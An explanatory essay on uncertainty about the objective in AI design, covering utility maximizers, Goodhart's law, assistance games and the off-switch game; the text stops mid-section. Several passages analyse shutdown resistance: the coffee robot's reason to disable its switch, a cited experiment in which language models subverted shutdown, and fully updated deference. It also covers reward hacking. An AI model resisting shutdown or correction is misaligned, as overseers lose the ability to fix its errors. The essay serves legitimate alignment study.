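# Uncertainty about the objective as a refinement of expected utility maximization

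## Utility maximizers and the complaints made against them

An expected utility maximizer is an agent that picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Economists have long used it as a model of rational choice, and AI researchers adopted it as a target for machine design. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns what such an agent would do with a badly chosen utility function. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed with several colleagues that an AI system should maximize human preferences while being uncertain what they are. Such a system still maximizes expected utility, but it holds beliefs about the utility function and can learn about it from people. Other researchers would rather limit how hard or how widely an agent optimizes, through satisficing, quantilization or impact penalties. Critics object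 to utility maximizers for several different reasons, and a proposal that answers one objection may not address another.

### Utility and expected utility

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces expected utility maximization to the seventeenth-century philosopher Antoine Arnauld, who proposed acting to maximize the expected value of the outcome. Daniel Bernoulli later replaced monetary value with an internal quantity, utility. In the twentieth century, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain conditions can be treated as if it maximized the expected value of a utility function. One of these conditions is transitivity, which requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. On this reading, a utility is a number that represents preference. It need not measure pleasure, and the agent need not calculate expected utilities.

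A small example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. Someone planning a long walk puts the chance of rain at 0.6 and has to decide whether to take an umbrella. Taking it means staying dry but encumbered, which has utility 5 in any weather. Leaving it means utility 0 in the rain and 10 in the sun. The expected utility of an action $a$ is the sum, over possible outcomes $o$, of each outcome's probability given that action times its utility:

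$$EU(a)=\sum_{o} P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

Taking the umbrella scores 5. Leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the maximizer takes it.

If the utilities change to 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking free in the sun, the ranking of the outcomes stays the same, but leaving the umbrella now scores 4.4 against 4 and the decision flips. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, would not have changed the decision, because it depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities. So anyone who writes a utility function for a machine has to get the trade-offs right as well as the order, which is hard when the outcomes are more complicated than these.

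Russell calls the usual way of building AI systems the standard model, in which people supply the objective and the machine does the rest. A machine built this way is a fixed-objective agent. It treats the utility function its designers gave it as certainly correct, though it can be uncertain about other things, such as the weather. Russell points out that AI researchers accepted in the 1980s that a machine must be uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of its actions, but they still assumed it knew the objective perfectly. Suppose the walker's true utilities are 5, 0 and 10 and the designers wrote down 4, 2 and 8. A fixed-objective agent leaves the umbrella at home, and it does not treat the walker's groan at the first drops of rain as evidence that the numbers were wrong.

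### Five complaints

The simplest complaint is that the proxy utility, the function the designers wrote down, differs from what they want. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, illustrate this with an agent that controls two railway switches. People assign 0.9 to letting both trains run straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to needlessly turning one of them, and 0 to turning both, which causes a crash. The agent's function matches theirs in three of the four states but assigns 1.0 to the crash, so a maximizer crashes the trains. Cross and colleagues also consider finite worlds in which people rate no state as perfect. They prove that if a test of the agent's values tolerates an error in even one state, some function that passes the test will lead a strong enough optimizer to the worst state. The proof doesn't give the probability that training would put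 the error in that state.

Another complaint is about how strongly a maximizer optimizes. A proxy can track the goal well in ordinary cases but fail in the extreme cases that a maximizer seeks out. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its popular wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth gives the example of a university department that maximizes its publication count and floods journals with variations of the same paper.

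The harm from optimizing a proxy depends on how its errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, $M = G + \xi$, and examine only the options that score highest on $M$. These options score high partly because they are good and partly because the discrepancy raises their scores. If the goal and discrepancy are independent and normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal among the top options falls to zero, but extremely slowly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this weak Goodhart. If very large discrepancies are common enough (a power-law tail heavier than the goal's), the correlation turns negative and pushing the measure higher makes the goal worse, which they call strong Goodhart. If the goal has the heavier tail, optimization remains useful, and *Take Goodhart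 Seriously* (2025) classes this case as benign.

Their rule of thumb for the thick-tailed case is that, with a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, being more selective than roughly the top half of the options can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14 percent. A maximizer takes the single highest-scoring option. The same thing happens in the training of current AI models when strong optimization pushes a system toward outputs that its evaluator rarely saw in training. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), superficial correlates of quality dominate the score for such outputs.

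The third complaint is that objectives leave out things people value. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, made no exception for food, and starved. In a statement reproduced in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* (2017), Russell made the general point that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values." Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs among them, and the agent's proxy covers only some. If optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because while any is above its minimum, the agent can reduce it and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the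 proxy includes.

Maximizing a proxy that omits something people value does not always leave them worse off. In a two-variable example from Neth, the result depends on the starting point. People value happiness $x$ and beauty $y$ equally, neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them by $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The proxy counts only happiness, so maximizing it drives beauty to zero and happiness to about 4.25, for a total value of about 4.25. That is a loss if the world began with 3 of each, but a slight gain if it began with 2 of each. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a stronger theorem in which the losses can be arbitrarily large, but Neth notes that it requires the lower bound on some omitted attribute to be low enough, so the possible loss depends on how far that attribute can fall.

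A utility maximizer can also have a reason to disable its off-switch. Russell's lecture slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, sum up the argument as "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Suppose a robot gets utility 1 for delivering coffee and 0 for failing, and there is a 10 percent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Leaving the switch alone has expected utility 0.9, while disabling it has expected utility 1 if doing so carries no penalty. The robot needs no survival instinct to prefer disabling the switch. It has a similar reason to resist correction: if it expects its owners to replace coffee with tea in its objective, it will rate that future poorly by its present objective. This resistance would do little harm if the objective were right, but it takes away people's means of fixing the problems described above.

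There is some evidence of this behavior in existing systems. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to complete a task. Most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, even though the system prompt is supposed to take precedence over other instructions. These results are consistent with the argument about expected utility, but they don't establish that language models are expected utility maximizers.

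The last complaint is more fundamental because it denies that there is a correct utility function to write down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that there may be no good answer to whether an ascetic monk's life is better or worse than a happy libertine's, yet assigning utilities to the two lives forces an answer. Benavoli and colleagues add that a person who has to choose between options she finds incomparable may choose differently on different days, and so look irrational to a machine that assumes she has a complete ranking. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the same objection to Russell's own proposal, because a machine that is unsure which utility function a person has still assumes that she has one.

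### Russell's diagnosis and his three principles

In *If We Succeed*, Russell calls the standard model "a mistake," despite its achievements, and traces the mistake to how AI researchers defined intelligence. They took a definition of human intelligence, that a person is intelligent to the extent that their actions are likely to get them what they want, and applied it to machines, so they had to give the machines objectives. But the objectives that matter are in people, and machines have no direct access to them. Russell would therefore define a beneficial machine as one whose actions can be expected to achieve *our* objectives. Such a machine is necessarily uncertain about what it is pursuing.

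Russell condenses the proposal into three principles:

1. The machine has a single aim, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can.
2. It starts out not knowing for certain what people prefer.
3. Whatever it learns about their preferences comes, in the end, from their behavior.

"Behavior" here includes commands, requests, permissions and inaction, as well as the artifacts and social structures people have built. It also includes a person reaching for the off-switch, which is why Russell expects such a machine to have a reason to leave the switch working.

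The principles still allow for a fixed-objective agent. Russell describes the standard model as "an extreme special case of the new model." The standard model applies only where it is reasonable to suppose that people can specify the relevant objectives completely and correctly, as in chess, if the machine can affect nothing beyond the board. An agent whose probability distribution over possible human utility functions puts probability 1 on one of them will choose exactly as a fixed-objective agent with that function would. The proposal therefore refines expected utility maximization by keeping the averaging and the choice of the highest average while dropping the assumption that the utility function is known.

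Russell would probably find "refinement" too modest a word, since he wants the field of AI to redefine itself. But the word seems right as a description of the mathematics. An agent that is uncertain about its objective still maximizes expected utility, so the refinement does not answer people who object to maximizing itself and would still object if the uncertainty were handled well.

### Four responses

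Objective uncertainty replaces the single utility function with a probability distribution over possible ones, which the agent updates as it observes people. An impact penalty reduces the agent's utility in proportion to how much it changes the world, or what anyone can achieve in it. A satisficer accepts any option that reaches a set threshold instead of seeking the best one. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted distribution, such as those a human might take, by expected utility and chooses at random from the top fraction.

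Objective uncertainty and impact penalties change what the agent maximizes. The agent still takes the option with the highest score, but the designers hope the score is a better one. Satisficing and quantilization can instead keep the same utility function and change the rule for choosing. In the umbrella example, an impact penalty or a distribution over utility functions would change the utilities of 5, 0 and 10. A satisficer with a threshold of 4 would keep those utilities but might still leave without the umbrella, because a score of 4 meets its threshold.

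Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed, outcome-based objective tends to produce catastrophe, and that under their conditions random or simple behavior is safe. They say designers could avoid catastrophe by either constraining the agent's capabilities or letting it keep learning human preferences as it acts. For constrained agents, they proved that however little information the designers convey about what they want, some proxy combined with some moderate degree of optimization does better than the best an agent could do in complete ignorance. The proof assumes that some of the policies an ignorant agent might equally well pick are in fact better than others. They leave a corresponding theorem for continued learning to future work.

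Their constrained agent also shows that changing the score can be hard to distinguish from changing the rule. It maximizes proxy reward minus a penalty for straying from a harmless default policy, so formally only the score has changed. But the penalty limits how hard the agent optimizes, which is also the purpose of a quantilizer.

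## How an agent maximizes a utility function it does not know

An agent that is uncertain about its objective needs a list of utility functions people might have and a probability for each. Let $\theta$ label a candidate, $U_\theta$ be the corresponding utility function, and $P(\theta)$ be the agent's probability that it is the right one. The agent works out each action's expected utility under every candidate, weights the results by the candidates' probabilities, and picks the action with the highest total:

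$$a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,\mathbb{E}[U_\theta(a)]$$

The agent averages twice, once over what might happen and once over what people might want. Craig Boutilier, a computer scientist who worked on software that makes decisions for its users, called the result "expected expected utility."

The rule is older than Russell's proposal. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) used it to advise medical patients when the software had only partial information about their preferences. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed it for advanced AI. The LessWrong entry *value learning* quotes his plan to give an agent "a pool of possible utility functions" with probabilities that depend on the agent's interactions so far.

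The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, as a fixed-objective agent does, so after an observation $x$ the posterior $P(\theta\mid x)$ is proportional to $P(x\mid\theta)P(\theta)$. But this agent cannot observe its utility function directly. To learn about it, the agent needs a model, $P(x\mid\theta)$, of how people with different utility functions behave. A bad model of people, or a bad prior, will lead it to the wrong conclusions.

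### When the uncertainty makes no difference

If the agent can never learn anything about $\theta$, its uncertainty has no effect on what it does that a suitable fixed objective would not also have. To see this, write out the expected utility of an action and change the order of the sums:

$$\sum_\theta P(\theta)\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,U_\theta(o)=\sum_o P(o\mid a)\Big[\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,U_\theta(o)\Big]=\sum_o P(o\mid a)\,\bar U(o)$$

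The bracket is a weighted average of the candidate functions, and $\bar U$ is an ordinary, fully specified utility function. The uncertain agent and an agent with the fixed objective $\bar U$ give every action the same score, so they make the same choice.

The proof extends to agents that act many times, with a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) in place of the action and a whole course of events in place of the outcome. The same two steps still hold, provided that nothing the agent observes along the way is evidence about $\theta$. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) state the result for Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent that moves through a series of states and collects rewards. They add that the result relies on the agent being unable to learn more about its reward function.

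So uncertainty about the objective does not by itself make an agent safer. If an agent has a rich distribution over human utility functions but expects no further evidence, it will pursue $\bar U$ as single-mindedly as an agent with a fixed objective, and every objection to proxy utilities also applies to $\bar U$.

Uncertainty about $\theta$ can make a difference when the agent's action gives the walker a chance to respond. The proof could change the order of the sums because $P(o\mid a)$ did not depend on $\theta$, just as whether it rains does not depend on what the walker wants. If the walker can respond, what happens next does depend on what the walker wants, so the utility can no longer be averaged over $\theta$ separately from the outcome probabilities.

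### What a question is worth

Suppose a software agent is booking a holiday for someone who is either a keen hiker or a keen museum-goer, with equal probability. The agent can choose the mountains, a city, or a small town with a few trails and one decent museum.

| Destination | Utility if hiker | Utility if museum-goer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountains | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| City | 0 | 10 | 5 |
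| Small town | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the agent can't learn more, it books the small town, which is not the best choice for either kind of traveler. A fixed-objective agent that took 5, 5 and 6 as the true utilities would do the same. The two agents can choose differently once they can ask, "Do you prefer hiking or museums?" If the traveler answers honestly, the uncertain agent books the mountains or the city accordingly and gets 10 in either case. The fixed-objective agent still books the small town, because it already takes the utilities to be 5, 5 and 6.

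The value of information is the expected utility of choosing after an observation minus the expected utility of choosing now:

$$\text{VOI}=\sum_x P(x)\max_a\mathbb{E}[U_\theta(a)\mid x]-\max_a\mathbb{E}[U_\theta(a)]$$

The value of asking here is 10 − 6 = 4, so the agent should ask unless asking would lower utility by more than 4. If the agent can only look at the traveler's old photographs, which point to the right type 80 percent of the time, it will follow them and expect 8, so looking is worth 2. If the photographs are right 60 percent of the time, following them yields 6, the same as the small town, so looking is worth nothing. Asking is also worth less when the agent is already confident. An agent that is 90 percent sure it has a hiker expects 9 from the mountains and can gain only 1 by asking. So an uncertain agent asks only when the answer could change its choice and the expected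 improvement is greater than the utility lost by asking.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that the value of free information cannot be negative, because an agent can always ignore it. According to London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, the guarantee requires that the information is free and that the agent's choices don't alter the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about. The guarantee can fail when other people react to what the agent does. London and Mohseni prove a similar theorem for an agent that refines its own values before acting. Russell's machine has the same reason to gather information before choosing, although it is trying to learn someone else's values.

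Chajewska and colleagues built an advice system on this calculation. Their test case was prenatal diagnosis, where a woman weighs the risk that a test causes a miscarriage against the risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. More than 70 outcomes were plausible, too many to ask about one by one. Their system starts with a prior, which could come from a database of other patients' utilities, and asks the question with the highest value of information. A typical question offers a choice between one outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The system updates on the answer and stops when the expected loss from acting on its current beliefs falls below a threshold.

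The agent looks only one question ahead, because computing the value of every possible series of questions is intractable. Boutilier's *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* instead treats the whole series as a single planning problem.

### Putting rival utility functions on one scale

The holiday example assumed that a hiker in the mountains is exactly as well off as a museum-goer in the city. As with the umbrella, tripling all of the museum-goer's utilities does not change any choice they lead to, so 0, 30 and 18 would fit as well as 0, 10 and 6. But with the tripled utilities, the averages become 5 for the mountains, 15 for the city and 12 for the small town, and the agent books the city without asking first. Adding a constant to one of the functions would not have changed the agent's choice, since it raises every option's average by the same amount.

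Stuart Armstrong discusses this problem in *Intertheoretic utility comparison: simple theory*. A mixture such as $pu+(1-p)v$ is well defined for two particular functions $u$ and $v$, but not for the preferences they represent. Boutilier (2003) likewise warned that decisions based on expected expected utility depend on exactly how each function is represented, and looked for conditions under which such decisions make sense. Philosophers face the same difficulty when they study how to act when unsure which moral theory is right. Carr (2018) notes in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* that extending expected utility to moral uncertainty requires the theories' utilities to be comparable.

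One remedy is to rescale every candidate function by a common rule before averaging. *Intertheoretic utility comparison: examples* describes several such rules. Max-min normalization assigns 1 to each function's best option and 0 to its worst. Max-mean normalization also assigns 1 to the best option, but sets the average over all options to 0. Both seem reasonable, but they can lead the agent to choose different options.

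Suppose the agent is 60 percent sure that the traveler wants the mountains and has no preference between the city and the small town, and 40 percent sure that the traveler would be equally happy anywhere but the mountains. Under max-min, the mountains score 0.6 and the other two score 0.4 each. Under max-mean, the utilities of the mountains, the city and the town become 1, −0.5 and −0.5 in the first function and −2, 1 and 1 in the second. The mountains then score −0.2 and the other two 0.1 each, so the agent avoids the mountains.

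That reversal depends on how many options are on the list. Without the small town, max-mean normalization favors the mountains again, although the town and the city were equivalent under both functions. Armstrong lists a condition, cloning indifference, that rules out this kind of dependence. The condition is sensible, but it doesn't settle which scale is right. Chajewska and colleagues assigned 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst for every patient, which is also a convention. It treats the gap between the two as equally important whichever utility function the patient has.

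Designers therefore have to choose a scale for each candidate utility function, and so decide how much each one counts. Because the agent can be uncertain about the objective, they don't have to name the right function. But if they choose the wrong scales, observing the traveler's ordinary choices cannot correct the mistake.

### The assistance game

In the holiday example the traveler did nothing except answer a question. People who work with a machine also act for themselves, and they can choose their actions with the machine in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modeled this as a game between a human **H** and a robot **R**. Their name for it, often shortened to CIRL, has largely given way to "assistance game." The game consists of:

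- a set of world states $S$;
- a set of actions for each player, $A^H$ and $A^R$;
- transition probabilities $T(s'\mid s,a^H,a^R)$ for the next state, given the current state and both actions;
- a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters;
- one reward function for both players, $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$;
- a prior $P_0(s_0,\theta)$ over the starting state and the parameter, which both players know;
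- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

At the start, chance draws a state and a value of $\theta$ from the prior. The human sees $\theta$ and the robot does not. In each round both players observe the state, act, see each other's action, and receive the same reward. The best pair of policies is the one that maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards:

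$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\Big]$$

Since a single function $R$ covers every value of $\theta$, whoever writes it has already put the rival objectives on a common scale.

The assistance game builds on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches a person and infers the reward function that would make the person's behavior optimal. A machine that then adopted that reward function as its own could end up imitating the person instead of helping. In an interview with the podcast AXRP, Dylan Hadfield-Menell imagined a robot that watches a person's morning routine, washes its own face and then tries to drink coffee. In an assistance game, the robot makes the coffee while the person washes, because it receives the same reward the person does.

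### Why the human teaches

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that people act as they would if unobserved. In an assistance game, the human has a reason to act more informatively, even at a small loss now, because the robot will act on what it infers and the human shares in the results. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) traces the word "cooperative" in the game's original name to this incentive.

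Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot starts with a uniform prior over $\theta$ from 0 to 1. The human goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Since the robot learns nothing more after the human's turn, the averaging result applies, and the robot should act as if $\theta$ equaled its posterior mean.

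Suppose $\theta=0.49$, a slight preference for staples. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that expected such behavior would conclude that $\theta$ is below 0.5, act on the mean of 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to this human. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot infers that $\theta$ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore gains 4.1 from the robot's production after losing 0.02 on their own.

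Making two staples leads to a total of 92 staples, worth $92(1-\theta)$, while making one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51. The two values are equal at $\theta=41/92$, or about 0.446. By symmetry, a human teaching the agent should make one of each for any $\theta$ between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas someone acting alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task. The human steers a robot around a grid with some areas more rewarding than others, and then the robot continues alone. In an expert demonstration, the human goes to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about anywhere else. In a teaching demonstration, the human visits several good areas. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, robots that had seen teaching demonstrations lost significantly less reward than those that had seen expert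 ones. The "human" was an algorithm, so the experiment measured how much teaching can help but not how well people teach.

### Planning under partial observation

To find the best pair of policies, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned the assistance game into a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which models a single agent that can't see the full state of the world and plans using its beliefs about that state. Here the agent is an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see. It tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule with an action for each possible $\theta$. The hidden state is the pair $(s,\theta)$, so there are $|S|\times|\Theta|$ hidden states. Some optimal pair of policies then depends only on the current state and the robot's posterior over $\theta$, so the robot doesn't have to remember the whole history as long as it keeps that posterior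 up to date.

This is much easier than the general problem of coordinating two players who each have private information, but it is still hard. If the human has 5 actions and $\theta$ has 10 possible values, the coordinator has $5^{10}$ rules to choose from, nearly ten million, at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor. Because the human already has full information, the method can work out the human's best action separately for each $\theta$. It also allows for humans who are not perfectly rational.

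The coordinator is a fiction, however. It assumes the players can agree on their policies before the human learns $\theta$, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that programming both players this way is impossible in reality. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied what happens without this agreement, using a game in which the human is still learning which of several options is best and can use actions purely as signals. Such signals can give optimal results, but the outcome can be arbitrarily bad if the robot decodes them differently from how the human encoded them. In the AXRP interview, he described assistance games as mainly an analytical tool and said the inference methods of the time were not good enough to track uncertainty about objectives in truly advanced systems.

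### Solving larger games

For years, researchers solved only small assistance games. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) report in *AssistanceZero* that games in earlier work had fewer than 20 possible goals, many of them tasks like collecting lemons on a small grid. Their own game has more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. In it, a person and an assistant build a house together in a version of the video game Minecraft, and only the person can see the plan. Each time a block is placed or removed, both players get +1 if the change brings the building closer to the plan and −1 if it takes it further away.

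A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, failed at this. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and reduced its reward, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even with adjustments, it built only about 7 percent of the house. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might prevent the person from acting so that it could do the work itself, a motive that the shared reward removes.

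AssistanceZero separates predicting the person's plan from choosing how to act on it. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by searching through possible sequences of moves. This search requires the reward and result of each move, which in an assistance game both depend on the hidden $\theta$. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict which type of block belongs at each location and what the person will do, then uses those predictions in its search. In tests with a simulated human, the assistant built 27 percent of the house and reduced the human's block placements and removals from 200 to 158. Together they completed more of the house than the human did alone.

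Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, which resembles an early stage in training chatbots. With a more realistic simulated human, the imitator built about 3 percent of the house and AssistanceZero built 26 percent. Real participants rated helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 for AssistanceZero, 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human assistant. Participants were impressed that when they broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often took down the others, because it treated the correction as evidence about the plan.

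This is good evidence that planning under uncertainty about a very complicated objective is feasible. But AssistanceZero finds the best response to a fixed human model built from recordings of five people, and doesn't compute how a person would best teach it. The training and test houses also came from the same dataset, so the assistant's prior was about right. Laidlaw and colleagues outline how the method might be used to train language models, with chat messages as actions and a hidden task description as $\theta$.

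Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, take up the teaching that AssistanceZero leaves out. In their example a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will add one more each. The person wants either two blocks at the side (call this the wide shape) or one at the side and one on top (the tall shape). The person places a block at the side. Someone who wants the wide shape would always do that, and someone who wants the tall shape and ignores the robot would do it half the time. If the robot's prior for the wide shape is $b$, its posterior is

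$$\frac{b}{b+\tfrac12(1-b)}=\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

This is below one half whenever $b$ is below one third. The robot then puts its block on top, and a person who wanted the wide shape cannot stop it with either available move, no matter how rational the robot thinks that person is.

A robot that expects to be taught reasons that a person who wanted the tall shape could have avoided the ambiguity by putting a block on top, so a block at the side must mean the wide shape. Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal solution in any game where each goal has its own signal and the human loses no reward by signaling. The computing time grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player. They leave games in which one signal fits several goals to future work.

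Expecting to be taught is risky if the person isn't teaching. With $b=0.3$, a robot that takes the person's moves at face value builds the wrong shape 30 percent of the time, whenever the person wants the wide one. A robot that expects teaching makes no mistakes with a person who teaches, but it builds the wrong shape 35 percent of the time with a person who ignores it, because half of those who want the tall shape start at the side. Lazarski and Fisac acknowledge earlier doubts of this kind and reply that the second robot at least gives people more control, since some action of theirs will always produce what they want. That is true, but people can use this control only if they know the code.

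In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask whether two players can develop a code as they play. In each round, the human sees a preference, which can change between rounds, and acts. The assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward. The number of possible pairs of policies grows exponentially, and is already about 30 billion with 10 preferences and 5 actions for each player. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give the first efficient algorithms with a proven guarantee. Over time, the players' average reward approaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The human's algorithm changes strategy only rarely, which gives the assistant time to adapt.

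Over $T$ rounds, the total shortfall from that 63 percent benchmark grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, or as $T^{1/2}$ if the players start with a shared mapping from the human's actions to assistant policies. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

The guarantee holds only if the human also follows the prescribed algorithm and the assistant sees the reward after each round. People don't usually choose their actions by algorithm, and an assistant that could observe how satisfied they were would be much less uncertain about their preferences. The running time is polynomial in the number of possible preferences, so the method is efficient for thousands of them but infeasible for the $10^{400}$ in the Minecraft game.

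## Why an uncertain maximizer lets itself be switched off

Russell expects a machine unsure of its objective to have a reason to leave its off-switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out how strong this reason is in the off-switch game, an assistance game in which each player moves at most once.

### The game and its payoffs

The robot is considering one action, $a$, which would give the human utility $U$. The human knows $U$, and the robot has only a probability distribution over it. If the robot ends up switched off, the payoff is 0, so $U$ is positive when the action is better than nothing and negative when it is worse. The robot moves first and has three options:

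- It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling the switch. The payoff is $U$.
- It can switch itself off. The payoff is 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, for a payoff of $U$, or switches it off, for a payoff of 0.

Both players receive the same payoff, and waiting is what deference means here. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$. Waiting then has expected utility $\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)U]$. Without waiting, the best the robot can do is the larger of $\mathbb{E}[U]$, from acting, and 0, from switching itself off. The difference is the robot's incentive to defer:

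$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

The robot waits if $\Delta$ is positive. If $\Delta$ is negative, it acts or switches itself off, whichever has the higher expected utility.

### Why a rational human always gets asked

A rational human allows the action exactly when $U$ is at least 0. Waiting therefore yields $U$ when $U$ is positive and 0 when it is negative, which is $\max\{U,0\}$. Whatever $U$ turns out to be, this is at least as much as the robot would get by acting or by switching itself off. The same is true on average, so $\Delta$ is never negative.

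Waiting beats acting by the expected harm that the human prevents, and it beats switching off by the expected benefit that the human lets through. $\Delta$ is the smaller of the two:

$$\Delta=\min\big\{\mathbb{E}[\max\{-U,0\}],\ \mathbb{E}[\max\{U,0\}]\big\}$$

Both terms are positive whenever the robot gives some probability to $U<0$ and some to $U>0$. Waiting is then strictly better than either alternative, even if the robot is highly confident that the action is good.

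The robot waits because waiting has the highest expected utility, without any added rule to obey or reward for being easy to correct. In 2015, Soares and colleagues had tried to modify a given utility function so that the agent would allow shutdown and otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the most this approach achieved was an agent that is indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

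The result depends on the robot treating the human's choice as evidence about $U$. Suppose it instead treats the switch as a random event, like a lightning strike, that leaves it running with probability $p$. Waiting is then worth $p\,\mathbb{E}[U]$, which is never more than the value of the better option, acting or switching off. This is the averaging result from the previous section, because a random event provides no evidence about the objective.

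A fixed-objective agent gains nothing from letting the human choose, since it already believes it knows $U$. If it is certain that $U=10$ and the human never stops a good action, waiting and acting both yield 10, so the agent is indifferent. If the human mistakenly stops good actions 1 percent of the time, waiting yields 9.9, and the agent prefers to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent certain of its objective will find waiting optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

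### The hotel

Russell illustrates the game with a personal assistant in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, and Neth (2025) retells the example in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. A robot must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It thinks the utility of the booking is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth the average, 10. If the robot asks, there is a 60 percent chance that Alice approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, and $\Delta$ is 18 − 10 = 8.

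Now suppose the robot is more confident, and its range runs from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40. Alice would approve with probability 0.9, and the booking would then be worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 40.5. The robot still asks, but its incentive to ask has fallen from 8 to 0.5.

The robot's incentive to ask shrinks faster than the probability of a bad booking. If the range is 100 wide and reaches down to $-c$, for any $c$ up to 50, the robot gives probability $c/100$ to a bad booking, and the average value of a bad booking is $-c/2$. So $\Delta=c^2/200$. When the probability of a bad booking drops from 40 to 10 percent, the incentive drops to a sixteenth of what it was. At 1 percent, it is 0.005.

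An incentive that small is enough if asking is free, but even a slight penalty for asking would outweigh it. If interrupting Alice lowers the payoff by 1, the first robot still asks and the second books without her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) credits Freedman and Gleave with showing in 2022 that the main results hold only if human feedback is free.

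In the game, the human's decision is also the robot's only source of information about $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself. The extreme case is the problem of fully updated deference, in which an agent has no reason left to defer once it has learned all it can.

### When the human makes mistakes

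The first theorem assumes a human who never errs. To remove that assumption, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a human who sometimes chooses wrongly, mostly when little is at stake:

$$\pi(U)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

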